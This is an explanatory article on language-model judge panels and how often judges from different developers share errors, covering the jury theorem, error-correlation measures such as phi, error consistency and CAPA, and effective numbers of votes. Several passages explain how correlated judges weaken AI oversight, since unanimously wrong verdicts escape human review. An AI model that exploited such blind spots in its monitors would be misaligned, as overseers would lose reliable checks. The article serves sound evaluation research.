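# How often language-model judges from different developers make the same mistakes

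## Judge panels and the assumption of independent errors

A language-model judge is a language model that grades, compares or labels text, usually text from another model. Researchers began using these judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because a program can't check for a single right wording in much of what people ask language models to write, such as summaries, explanations and long answers to open questions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. In the paper's tests, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another.

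### Verdicts and their uses

A judge receives instructions, the item to assess and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a verdict in the prescribed format. The simplest format is pass or fail, which *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses for a Google benchmark of faithfulness to a source document. The judge reads the document, a user's request and a model's response, and passes the response only if every claim in it is supported by the document or needs no support. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie.

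A rubric breaks the verdict into stated criteria. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had people list the facts that a good answer to each question about an image must contain. One question showed a Mexican locomotive and asked what it was and when it was introduced. The response identified the engine correctly but gave the years 1939 and 1945 where the rubric had 1949, so the judge credited it with one of the two essential facts and also recorded a contradiction. Other rubrics describe each point on a scale, and the judge chooses one. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) note in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that rubric-based judging is attracting attention as a training tool because it can be used for tasks whose results are otherwise hard to verify.

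Leaderboards turn the verdicts into a score, typically the share of a model's responses that pass. Developers also use verdicts in training, as in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a language model replaces human raters in supplying the preferences that determine the reward. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, introduced the term. Its procedure generates two responses to a prompt and asks a model which of them better satisfies a written principle. The researchers use many such choices to train a preference model, a network that assigns a score to any response. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so that its responses score higher. Bai and colleagues used a model's labels only for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness.

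In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) give a judge a text and two candidate responses, and record the probability that it assigns to answering "1" and to answering "2". They repeat the query with the candidates in reverse order, because order affects the verdict, and average the two results. They then train a reward model to reproduce the averaged probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.4. They also tried training without a reward model. In that version, the judge rates each new response from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average of the ten possible scores, each weighted by the probability that the judge gives it, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) includes a similar set-up as a baseline, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge.

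Lee and colleagues estimated that labels from a model cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. But a mistaken verdict does more damage in training than on a leaderboard, where it moves a score by a fraction of a point. The reward model learns the mistake, and reinforcement learning then pushes the new model toward the kind of responses the judge wrongly preferred.

### Why people mix developers

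When an evaluation uses a single judge, every mistake the judge makes affects the result. People first worried about favouritism. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and that Anthropic's Claude-v1 gave its own answers one 25% higher, but they had too little data to establish whether models generally favour their own answers. If a judge does favour its own outputs, a leaderboard that relies on it alone will favour its developer.

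The common remedy is a panel, which combines the verdicts of several judges on the same item. The judges preferably come from different families, where a family is all the models from one developer, such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Panels usually decide by majority vote. FACTS Grounding uses judges from three families (Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet), but it averages their pass rates instead of taking a vote on each response.

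Judge panels in their present form date from 2024, when Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues at Cohere proposed replacing one large judge with a jury of smaller models in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. Their jury combined Cohere's Command R, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. They found that it agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the price. They credit a 2023 method by Ruosen Li and two co-authors with using several judges earlier, though that method used only large models and only pairwise comparisons. The jury decided right-or-wrong verdicts by majority vote. It averaged scores from 1 to 5, because three judges choosing among five scores often produce no majority.

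Panels are far from universal, partly because they take more computation. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) compares a three-judge vote with single judges, then keeps one judge for this reason. People who do use panels expect them to do more than dilute favouritism. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, describes their reasoning, which long predates language models: judges from different providers, with different training data, should make different errors, so a majority vote should cancel most of them.

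### The Condorcet jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) concerns a majority vote between two options, one of them correct. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) states its two conditions in modern form. Competence requires that every voter has the same probability p of being right, and that p is greater than one half. Independence requires that whether one voter is right does not change the probability that another is. If both conditions hold, the probability that the majority is correct rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty.

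Adding two judges to a panel with an odd number of members can change the verdict only when a single vote separates the two sides. The new judges correct a wrong majority if both are right, and overturn a right one if both are wrong. The ratio of corrections to new errors is p to 1 − p, where p is the probability that each judge is right. For judges who are right 68% of the time, that is a little over two to one, so each added pair makes the panel more accurate. If p is below one half, each added pair makes the panel less accurate.

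When nine such judges vote on a two-way choice, such as whether a response is faithful to its document, the majority is right if at least five of them are. The probability that exactly five are right is 126 × 0.68⁵ × 0.32⁴, or 19.2%, where 126 is the number of ways to choose five judges out of nine. The probability is 27.2% for exactly six, 24.8% for seven, 13.2% for eight and 3.1% for all nine. The majority is therefore right 87.5% of the time, compared with 68% for a single judge, and the only added expense is the extra calls. A panel of three would reach 75.8%, and a panel of five 80.9%. Kohli's nine judges were also about 68% accurate on average, though on a three-way task, and that panel proved to be worth about two independent votes.

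If the nine judges are instead copies of one judge, each receiving the same prompt and returning the same verdict, every vote is unanimous and the majority is right 68% of the time, the same as a single copy. Ninety copies would do no better. The competence condition still holds, but the judges' errors are no longer independent, so the panel loses the entire gain of almost twenty percentage points.

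Shared errors also make a unanimous vote less reliable. Nine independent judges, each 68% accurate, agree unanimously on only about 3% of items, but they are right on 99.9% of those. Nine copies of one such judge agree on every item and are wrong on about a third of them. Treating unanimous verdicts as near-certain and sending only split votes to a human therefore assumes that the judges' errors are independent.

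### Agreement and shared error

The rate at which judges agree does not by itself show whether their errors are independent, because it combines cases where they all match the gold label with cases where they make the same error. The gold label is the verdict that a study treats as correct, taken from human annotators or from a checkable answer. The table shows four invented pairs of judges, each pair grading 100 items with two possible verdicts.

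| Pair of judges | Both right | One right, one wrong | Both wrong | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each right on 90, independent errors | 81 | 18 | 1 | 82 |
| Each right on 68, overlapping errors | 59 | 18 | 23 | 82 |
| Each right on 68, independent errors | 46 | 44 | 10 | 56 |
| Each right on 68, identical copies | 68 | 0 | 32 | 100 |

The last column shows agreement between judges, which is easy to compute because it needs no gold label, but is not very informative on its own. The pairs in the top two rows agree equally often, yet one pair shares a single error and the other shares 23. Agreement with the gold label is each judge's own accuracy, which is the same in the lower three rows even though the shared errors range from 10 to 32. Agreement in error, the "both wrong" column, determines whether a vote can help, because another judge can correct a mistake only on items where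 that judge does not make it too. With three or more options, two judges may both miss the gold label and still disagree because they chose different wrong answers.

The gold label is also flawed because it discards disagreement among human annotators. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, give the example of an item on which 60% of annotators choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third. The gold label records only the first, so a judge that picks the second and a judge that picks the third count as equally wrong, even though three times as many annotators chose the second.

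### Independence given the true answer

Two good judges will often agree, even if they have nothing else in common, because both are usually right. So the usual requirement is that their verdicts be independent given the true answer. Among responses that contain an unsupported claim, learning that one judge passed a response should not change the probability that another judge passed it. The same must hold among faithful responses. For a fixed true answer, then, P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong).

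Judges must then be competent on each true answer separately, which high overall accuracy does not guarantee. Jacovi and colleagues tested their judges on about 400 responses with human labels, 87% of them faithful. With its best prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human label 87% of the time but caught only 44% of the unfaithful responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 55% and GPT-4o 68%. Even if the three erred independently, a majority vote would catch only about 58%, fewer than GPT-4o alone.

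Independence is even harder to secure. Voters who never influence each other still make the same mistakes when something influences them all, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to assume otherwise. For human voters, it lists shared evidence, concepts and methods, and surroundings as common influences. Language-model judges on a panel normally run without seeing one another's verdicts, but they read the same item, often under the same instructions, and they learned from overlapping text. Cheng and colleagues chose Wikipedia as the source for one of their benchmarks because people widely assume that it forms a significant part of every model's training data.

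A single shared cause of error can greatly reduce a panel's accuracy. Suppose that four items in five are straightforward, and each judge is right on 80% of them. The fifth contains something that misleads the judges, such as a false date repeated on many websites, and each judge is right on only 20% of such items. Overall accuracy is again 68%. If errors are fully independent within each type of item, a majority of nine is right on 98% of the straightforward items and 2% of the misleading ones. Its overall accuracy is 78.8%, well below the 87.5% predicted by the theorem. A larger panel would recover little of the difference, because accuracy approaches only 80%, the share of straightforward items, as judges are added without limit. The encyclopedia gives the general result that the accuracy of a group's majority is limited by the circumstances its members share, however large the group.

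Nine independent judges, nine judges with a common weakness and nine copies of one judge can all have the same individual accuracy, so individual scores can't distinguish them. Telling them apart requires every judge's verdict on every item, along with the item's gold label. With these records, researchers can measure where real panels, with members from several developers, fall between nine independent judges and nine copies of one.

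## Measuring shared error between two judges

Suppose two judges, A and B, answer the same 1,000 questions, each with four options and one correct answer. The questions could be grading tasks with four possible labels or ordinary exam questions, because the measures below need only the correct answer and the option each judge chose. Each judge is wrong on 100 questions. Both are wrong on 40, and on 30 of those they choose the same wrong option. These invented results give the following table.

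| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| A wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

If the errors were independent, A would miss a tenth of the 100 questions that B misses, so there would be 10 joint errors, but this pair has 40. Researchers have scored this excess in several ways, and some measures also take into account the 30 identical wrong answers.

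### Errors on the same questions

The table is enough to calculate the error correlation φ. Each judge has a column with a 1 for each question it gets wrong and a 0 for each one it gets right. φ is the Pearson correlation between the two columns, which is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is the actual rate of joint error minus the rate under independence, or 0.040 − 0.010 = 0.030. If a judge gets a share p of the questions wrong, its column has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3 for both judges here. So φ = 0.030 / (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.33. Independent judges would have a φ of 0, and judges that are wrong on exactly the same questions would have a φ of 1.

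Error consistency comes from research on vision. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, wanted to know whether image-recognition networks and people stumble over the same pictures. (The networks did resemble one another, but their errors overlapped with people's little more than chance would produce.) Their calculation begins with the share of questions on which the two judges have the same result, whether right or wrong. For A and B this is (840 + 40) / 1,000 = 0.88. Independent judges with the same accuracies would match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the questions. Error consistency is the excess over chance as a fraction of the largest excess possible:

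(0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

This measure applies the formula for Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between human raters, to whether the judges' answers are right instead of to the answers themselves.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that when two judges are equally accurate, their error consistency equals the probability of copying in a model where one judge sometimes copies the other's result and otherwise answers independently. A score of 0.33 therefore corresponds to B copying A's result on a third of the questions. The two would share about 33 of A's 100 errors through copying and about 7 more by chance on the remaining questions, which gives the 40 shared errors in the table.

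φ and error consistency are both 0.33 here because A and B have the same accuracy. Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, show that kappa and the correlation coefficient match when the table is symmetric and can differ when it is not. Take a judge with a 10% error rate and another with a 5% error rate, and suppose that every error of the better judge is also an error of the weaker one. No greater overlap is possible, yet φ is only 0.69 and error consistency only 0.64. Klein and colleagues therefore advise against taking error consistency at face value unless the accuracies are well matched. If one judge makes no errors at all, error consistency is 0 whatever the other does, and φ has no value because its denominator is zero.

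Researchers disagree about whether to use kappa or φ. Geirhos and colleagues leave out the Pearson correlation, citing earlier work that found it unsuitable for measuring agreement. Kohli prefers φ, arguing that kappa mixes up how common errors are with how dependent they are. That argument is only partly convincing, since the maximum value of φ also depends on the error rates. Kohli's stronger reason is that the formula for a panel's effective number of votes requires Pearson correlations, because these determine how much the average of several votes varies.

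Neither score is easy to compare between weak and strong judges. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models each verdict as determined by whether a hidden score passes a threshold, and notes that the same level of agreement can correspond to very different correlations between two judges' hidden scores when approval rates differ. If the hidden scores are normally distributed, a φ of 0.33 corresponds to an underlying correlation of 0.50 for judges that are wrong half the time, 0.61 for judges that are wrong on 10% of items, and about 0.77 for judges that are wrong on 1%. Under this model, a constant φ while judges improved would mean that their hidden scores were becoming more correlated.

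Small samples also make both scores less precise. One additional joint error raises either score by 0.01 with 1,000 questions and 100 errors per judge, but by 0.11 with 100 questions and 10 errors per judge. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs with a true error consistency of 0.5 and found that the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 items, and wider for judges that were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. They recommend estimating the interval by bootstrapping: drawing many random samples of the questions with replacement and recomputing the score for each.

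### The same wrong answer

φ and error consistency would be the same if A and B had chosen different wrong options on all 40 of their joint errors. But this would affect a vote, because two wrong judges can outvote a third that is right only if they choose the same wrong option.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measure how often two models give the same wrong answer on the questions that both get wrong. Questions that both get right therefore don't inflate the figure. For A and B, agreement when both are wrong is 30 / 40 = 0.75. Judges that picked at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The chance level falls as options are added. It was 0.127 on one leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied, where most questions had ten options and some had as few as three.

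The rate of agreement when both judges are wrong does not measure how often both are wrong. If A and B had both been wrong on only 12 questions, close to the 10 expected under independence, and had given the same answer on nine of them, the rate would still be 0.75. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, avoid this problem by dividing the number of identical wrong answers by the number of questions on which at least one model is wrong. In the table, A and B give the same wrong answer on 30 of 160 such questions, or 19%. This equals the chance that both are wrong if at least one is (40 / 160 = 0.25) multiplied by the chance that they agree if both are wrong (0.75). With only 12 joint errors, nine of them identical, the result would be 9 / 188, or about 5%.

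### CAPA

Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, combines several of these ideas. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed it from error consistency and used it to study both judges' scores and the effect of capability on shared error. It keeps the same overall form:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

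Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from the probabilities it assigns to the options. For one question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement:

observed agreement = average of Σ q₁(o) · q₂(o)

Here q₁(o) and q₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models assign to option o. For chance agreement, let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option, and k the number of options in a question:

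chance agreement = a₁ · a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

The product a₁ · a₂ is the chance that two independent models are both right. The rest of the formula is the chance that both are wrong and choose the same one of the k − 1 wrong options.

Many commercial judges return a verdict without probabilities. For these judges, Goel and colleagues assign probability 1 to the chosen option and 0 to the others. The observed agreement between A and B is then (840 + 30) / 1,000 = 0.870, since the 10 joint errors with different answers no longer count as agreement. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.8133. So CAPA = (0.870 − 0.8133) / (1 − 0.8133) = 0.30, slightly below the error consistency of 0.33.

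One of CAPA's three aims is to adjust for accuracy, because plain percentage agreement makes any two accurate models look alike. Cohen's kappa in its original form does not solve this, since it does not account for which answers are correct. It also relies on how often each rater uses each category, but the options in a multiple-choice test can be reordered, so "option B" is not a meaningful category.

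CAPA also distinguishes between different wrong answers, which neither error consistency nor φ does. Goel and colleagues describe an extreme case in which two models get every question wrong but never give the same answer, and error consistency treats them as being in perfect agreement.

The third aim is to use the models' probabilities. Suppose that one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%. Measures based on top choices record complete disagreement, although the models' probabilities are almost identical. The same measures record complete agreement between a model at 99% and 1% and a model at 51% and 49%, although the first is nearly certain and the second is almost evenly split. CAPA's observed agreement is 0.50 for the first pair and 0.51 for the second. Measures of the distance between probability distributions also use the probabilities, but they don't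 adjust for accuracy.

A drawback of using probabilities is that confidence affects the score. Take two identical copies of a judge that is right on 90% of two-way questions and always assigns 80% probability to the option it picks. The copies make every mistake together, yet their CAPA is only 0.17. If the judge assigns 99% to its pick instead, CAPA rises to 0.90, though no verdict changes. Goel and colleagues consider this sensitivity an advantage for measuring how similarly two models behave. For a panel that counts only verdicts, it is better to compute CAPA from hard predictions, which gives the copies a score of 1.

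### Attractive wrong options

Goel and colleagues calculate CAPA's chance term by assuming that a model's errors spread evenly over the wrong options. They needed some assumption, and the simplest alternative, leaving out the factor 1/(k − 1), would amount to assuming that all wrong answers fall on the same option. But some wrong options are usually more tempting than others. For example, if a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra, Sydney, Perth and Darwin, most wrong answers will be Sydney.

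Suppose 80% of the wrong answers to each question go to one option and 10% go to each of the other two. If two judges make their errors independently and both are wrong, they choose the same wrong option with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. If wrong answers were spread evenly across the three options, that probability would be 0.33. When A and B were both wrong, their agreement rate was 0.75, which is far above 0.33 but only a little above 0.66. Most of their apparent similarity in choosing wrong answers could therefore come from the questions.

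The effect on CAPA depends on the judges' accuracy. A and B are so rarely wrong that a better chance term lowers their score only from 0.30 to 0.29. If two judges are each right half the time, their errors are independent, and their wrong answers are spread across the options in the same proportions, their observed agreement is 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.66 = 0.415. CAPA's chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.25 × 1/3 = 0.333, so they score 0.12 instead of 0.

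Tieman and Markou tested the assumption on 38 language models and found that two models' wrong answers coincided at up to 3.2 times the predicted rate of 1/(k − 1). They instead estimate the chance level from the data. For each pair of models, they calculate how often two wrong answers from the other 36 models match on each question, and use the average as the baseline for their own score. On multiple-choice benchmarks, CAPA was higher than that score for the same pair, as expected when a baseline is too low, but the two measures ranked the pairs in almost the same order. CAPA is therefore more reliable for comparing pairs than for deciding whether a particular pair is more alike than chance.

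The corrected baseline has a drawback for assessing a panel. If nearly every model believes the same falsehood, the other 36 models will often give identical wrong answers, and Tieman and Markou's score will count that much agreement as chance. This is reasonable for testing whether two models are unusually similar, but the correction doesn't change how often the shared falsehood makes the panel's vote wrong.

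For questions with free-text answers, Goel and colleagues suggest a version of CAPA that sets the chance of identical wrong answers to zero, because the number of possible answers is unlimited. That assumption would fail for an arithmetic problem with one common mistake.

### Two-way verdicts

Many judges choose between two verdicts, such as pass and fail, or the first response and the second. Only one verdict can be wrong in each case, so two judges that are both wrong always agree, whether they are independent or copies of each other. Their rate of agreement when both are wrong is therefore useless as a measure of shared error. If a pairwise comparison allows ties, there are two possible wrong verdicts and the measure becomes somewhat informative, since judges choosing between those two at random would agree half the time.

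For two-way verdicts, CAPA with hard predictions is the same as error consistency, because the factor 1/(k − 1) equals 1 and every joint error counts as agreement. If the table for A and B described pass-or-fail verdicts, all 40 joint errors would be identical and both measures would give 0.33. A finding that models often choose the same wrong option in a four-option exam therefore can't be carried over directly to judges that pass or fail a response. The two settings can be compared on how often models are wrong on the same items.

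Even that comparison can mislead if it pools items with different true answers. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* warns that a pooled score blends the error correlation on good items with the one on bad items, in proportions that depend on the mix of items. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 items are faithful responses and 200 are unfaithful. Each judge wrongly fails 1% of the faithful responses and wrongly passes 46% of the unfaithful ones, for a total of 8 + 92 = 100 errors. If the judges err independently within each group, they will both be wrong on about 42 of the unfaithful responses (0.46 × 0.46 × 200) and almost none of the faithful ones. The pooled φ is then 0.36, higher than the φ for A and B, although φ within each group is 0.

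### False agreement

One way to avoid this mixture is to look only at items with the same true answer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) does this for false claims. Its rate of false agreement is the share of all false claims that both judges accept. False agreement matters most where people investigate only the claims on which the two judges disagree.

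The rate follows from the definition of φ. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that the two judges accept. The covariance of their errors is the rate of false agreement minus p₁ · p₂. It is also φ times the product of the two standard deviations. Setting the two expressions equal gives

false agreement = p₁ · p₂ + φ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁ · p₂ is the rate at which both judges would err if their errors were independent, and the second term accounts for their correlation. If the 1,000 items for A and B were all false claims, the formula would give 0.01 + 0.33 × 0.09, or about 0.04, which matches the 40 joint errors in the table. The formula also holds for joint errors on any other set of items, provided p₁, p₂ and φ are all measured on that set.

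The error rates alone limit how large or small false agreement can be. Two judges cannot share more errors than the better one makes, so the upper bound is the smaller of p₁ and p₂. The lower bound is p₁ + p₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative. It is above zero only for poor judges. For example, if one accepts 60% of false claims and the other 55%, their errors must overlap on at least 15% of those claims. Gorbett and colleagues found a positive lower bound in just over half of the cases where they compared models' own yes-or-no answers, because the models tended to answer yes.

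Two judges with error rates of 10% and 5% would both accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors were independent, 2.7% at a φ of 0.33, and at most 5%. This joint rate can therefore vary tenfold with no change in either judge's accuracy. Gorbett and colleagues also calculate the share of the better judge's errors that the other judge exposes by disagreeing. That share is 90% for independent judges, 46% at a φ of 0.33, and zero at the upper bound, where φ reaches its maximum of 0.69. Because that maximum is below 1, they also report φ as a fraction of it, so a φ of 0.33 here would become 0.33 / 0.69, or 0.48.

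The formula also shows why choosing a second judge whose errors are less correlated with the first's may not give a better pair. Suppose judge A, which accepts 10% of false claims, can be paired with B or with one of two weaker judges, C and D.

| A's partner | False claims the partner accepts | φ with A | False agreement | Share of A's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10% | 0.33 | 4.0% | 60% |
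| C | 25% | 0.20 | 5.1% | 49% |
| D | 45% | 0 | 4.5% | 55% |

Replacing B with C lowers the correlation by more than a third but raises false agreement, because C accepts so many false claims that more of its errors coincide with A's by chance. Even D, whose errors are independent of A's, is a worse check than B. An independent judge would have to accept fewer than 40% of false claims to do better than B. Someone who chooses a second judge from another developer to reduce φ therefore needs to know its error rate too. Gorbett and colleagues also examined how much false agreement falls in practice when the two models come from different families.

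A pair of judges is worth recommending only if its rate of false agreement is low and the share of true claims the judges reject is acceptable. A judge that rejected every claim would bring the rate of false agreement to zero, but it would be useless.

All of these calculations require gold labels, which people seldom have for the material they most want to check. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute called the consistency floor. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", so that exactly one is true. A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two judges each accept both, they must have accepted the same false claim, even if no one knows which claim is false. In their example, two judges assess 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of those pairs they also both accept the true claim,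 so the floor is 6% and false agreement is 10%. In the other 4, the judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, which looks like a correct answer without labels. The floor is therefore lowest for judges that rarely contradict themselves, even if they share many errors.

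## Measuring independence in a whole panel

A panel of nine judges has 36 pairs, and it is hard to tell from 36 values of φ how much voting can help. Researchers usually convert the mean, φ̄, into an effective number of votes, which is the number of independent judges whose average would vary as much as the actual panel's. Because this number is calculated only from pairs, it can fail to reflect cases where the whole panel fails at once.

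### The effective number of votes

As in the calculation of φ, score each judge 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The average of the k scores is the share of the panel that is wrong on that item. Suppose every judge has the same error rate p. Each score then has variance σ² = p(1 − p), and the scores of two judges with error correlation φ have covariance φσ². The variance of the sum is made up of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, since each pair counts twice. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

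variance = [kσ² + k(k − 1)φ̄σ²] / k² = σ² × [1 + (k − 1)φ̄] / k

The average of n independent judges would have variance σ²/n. The two variances are equal when

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

Kohli takes this formula from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it in 1965 to calculate the effective size of a sample whose members resemble one another, as people from the same household do. The panel has k effective votes when φ̄ is 0 and one when φ̄ is 1. For values in between, the variance can't fall below φ̄σ² no matter how many judges the panel has, so the effective number of votes can't rise above 1/φ̄.

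| φ̄ | 3 judges | 9 judges | 21 judges | Ceiling, 1/φ̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

At a φ̄ of 0.4, three judges provide two thirds of the votes that an unlimited panel could, and going from nine judges to 21 adds a fifth of a vote. Kohli's nine judges are worth about two votes, which is close to this row.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a more extreme case and separates a judge's lasting biases from the noise that differs each time it judges. Twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. Their noise is independent, so averaging their scores cuts it to 0.29 of one judge's. The panel's scores become much steadier but remain almost as biased as a single judge's, so someone who tested the panel only by running it twice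 would see consistent scores despite the bias.

The table holds φ̄ constant as the panel grows, but in practice φ̄ depends on which judges are added. For example, a panel might have six copies of one judge and three other judges, all with the same error rate, where the three others err independently of the copies and of each other. Of the 36 pairs, 15 have a φ of 1 and the rest have a φ of 0, so φ̄ is 0.42 and the panel has 2.1 effective votes. Removing five of the copies leaves four independent judges and four effective votes. The extra copies lower the number of effective votes because an equal-weight average gives the errors shared by all six copies two thirds of the total weight.

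To check for such clusters, Kohli also divides k by the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations, which measures the strongest common pattern in the judges' errors. When all pairs are equally correlated, this gives the same answer as the formula. For the six copies and three others, it gives 1.5 instead of the formula's 2.1. The two figures were nearly equal on Kohli's own panel, so the mean correlation was a fair summary there.

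A large group can be reliable even when its members' votes are correlated, if the average covariance between members shrinks towards zero as the group grows. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) attributes this result to Marcus Pivato. To meet Pivato's condition, a judge panel would have to keep adding judges that are nearly uncorrelated with most of the existing ones.

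### Effective votes and majority accuracy

A panel with three effective votes is not necessarily as accurate as three independent judges, because the formula describes how much the judges' average varies and does not measure their accuracy. Judges that are wrong on 60% of items have the same σ² as judges that are wrong on 40%, so a panel of the first kind can have the same effective number as a panel of the second.

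The substitution also fails for good judges. Suppose that each judge is wrong on 10% of items and every pair has a φ of 0.33. A very large panel then approaches three effective votes. Three independent judges with that error rate would produce a wrong majority on 2.8% of items. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, show that under equal correlation the error of a growing panel converges to a limit that is generally above zero. In the earlier model of normally distributed hidden scores, the limit for a majority vote is

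Φ(−Φ⁻¹(1 − p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores. For the judges above, ρ is 0.61 and the limit is 5.0%. The unlimited panel is wrong nearly twice as often as the three independent judges to which the formula equates it.

### Joint failure with the same pairwise figures

The 5.0% figure depends on the hidden scores being normally distributed, and pairwise correlations cannot confirm that they are. For example, suppose that three judges are each wrong on half of the items, and that judges A and B err independently. Judge C's errors can still depend on the combination of A's and B's errors while being uncorrelated with either judge's errors alone.

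| Judge C is wrong | All three wrong | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| When exactly one of A and B is wrong | 0 | 1/4 |
| On half of the items, independently of A and B | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| When A and B are both right or both wrong | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Every pair of judges in every row has a φ of 0, so each panel has three effective votes. Yet the all-wrong rate β, the share of items that every member gets wrong, ranges from zero to a quarter. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) uses the top and bottom rows to prove that no statistic calculated from pairwise correlations can determine β for three or more models.

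The majority vote is most accurate in the row where the judges are most often wrong together. The judges average one and a half errors per item in every row, and two errors on an item are enough to make the vote wrong. When all three judges are wrong on the same item, the third error doesn't change the result, and fewer errors remain to make the vote wrong on other items. The vote can therefore be accurate when β is high and very inaccurate when β is zero.

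The same thing happens with judges that are right more than half the time. Before language models were used as judges, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, listed every way in which three classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) could each be right on six items out of ten. In three of these panels, the two classifiers in every pair are both right on four items and both wrong on two, which gives a φ of 0.17. The majority is right on four items in the first of these panels, six in the second and eight in the third, while all three classifiers are wrong on zero, one and two items respectively. A majority vote among classifiers that are each 60% accurate can therefore be 40% or 80% accurate with the same pairwise figures.

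Error rates and pairwise correlations don't fully determine how often a majority is right, as Kaniovski (2008) explains in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*. Nine judges can produce 512 different patterns of right and wrong verdicts on an item. Their nine error rates and 36 correlations, plus the requirement that the probabilities add up to one, give only 46 equations for the 512 probabilities. The rest depends on correlations among three or more judges, which take a great deal of data to estimate. Kaniovski proves two theorems for juries of equally competent members, each with a different assumption about these higher-order correlations. Positive pairwise correlation makes a competent jury less accurate in one theorem and has no effect on accuracy in the other. Pairwise data alone therefore give only a best and a worst case for majority accuracy.

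### The all-wrong rate

The direct way to find β is to count the items that every judge gets wrong. If k judges err independently and each is wrong with probability q, then β = qᵏ. For nine judges that are each wrong 32% of the time, this is about one item in 28,000, so even a few such items in a test of 1,000 would be strong evidence against independence.

These items matter because, as Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) note in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, a user who sees only the votes can't tell a unanimously wrong panel from a unanimously right one. An error that all members share is called a common-mode error, which averaging does not reduce and disagreement does not reveal.

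Their model does provide an indirect check. If nine independent judges were each right on 68% of two-way verdicts, at least two would vote for each side on 84% of items. If a real panel splits this way much less often, and easy items and differences in accuracy do not explain the gap, its errors are probably dependent. Counting the splits requires no gold labels, but the comparison requires an estimate of the judges' accuracy.

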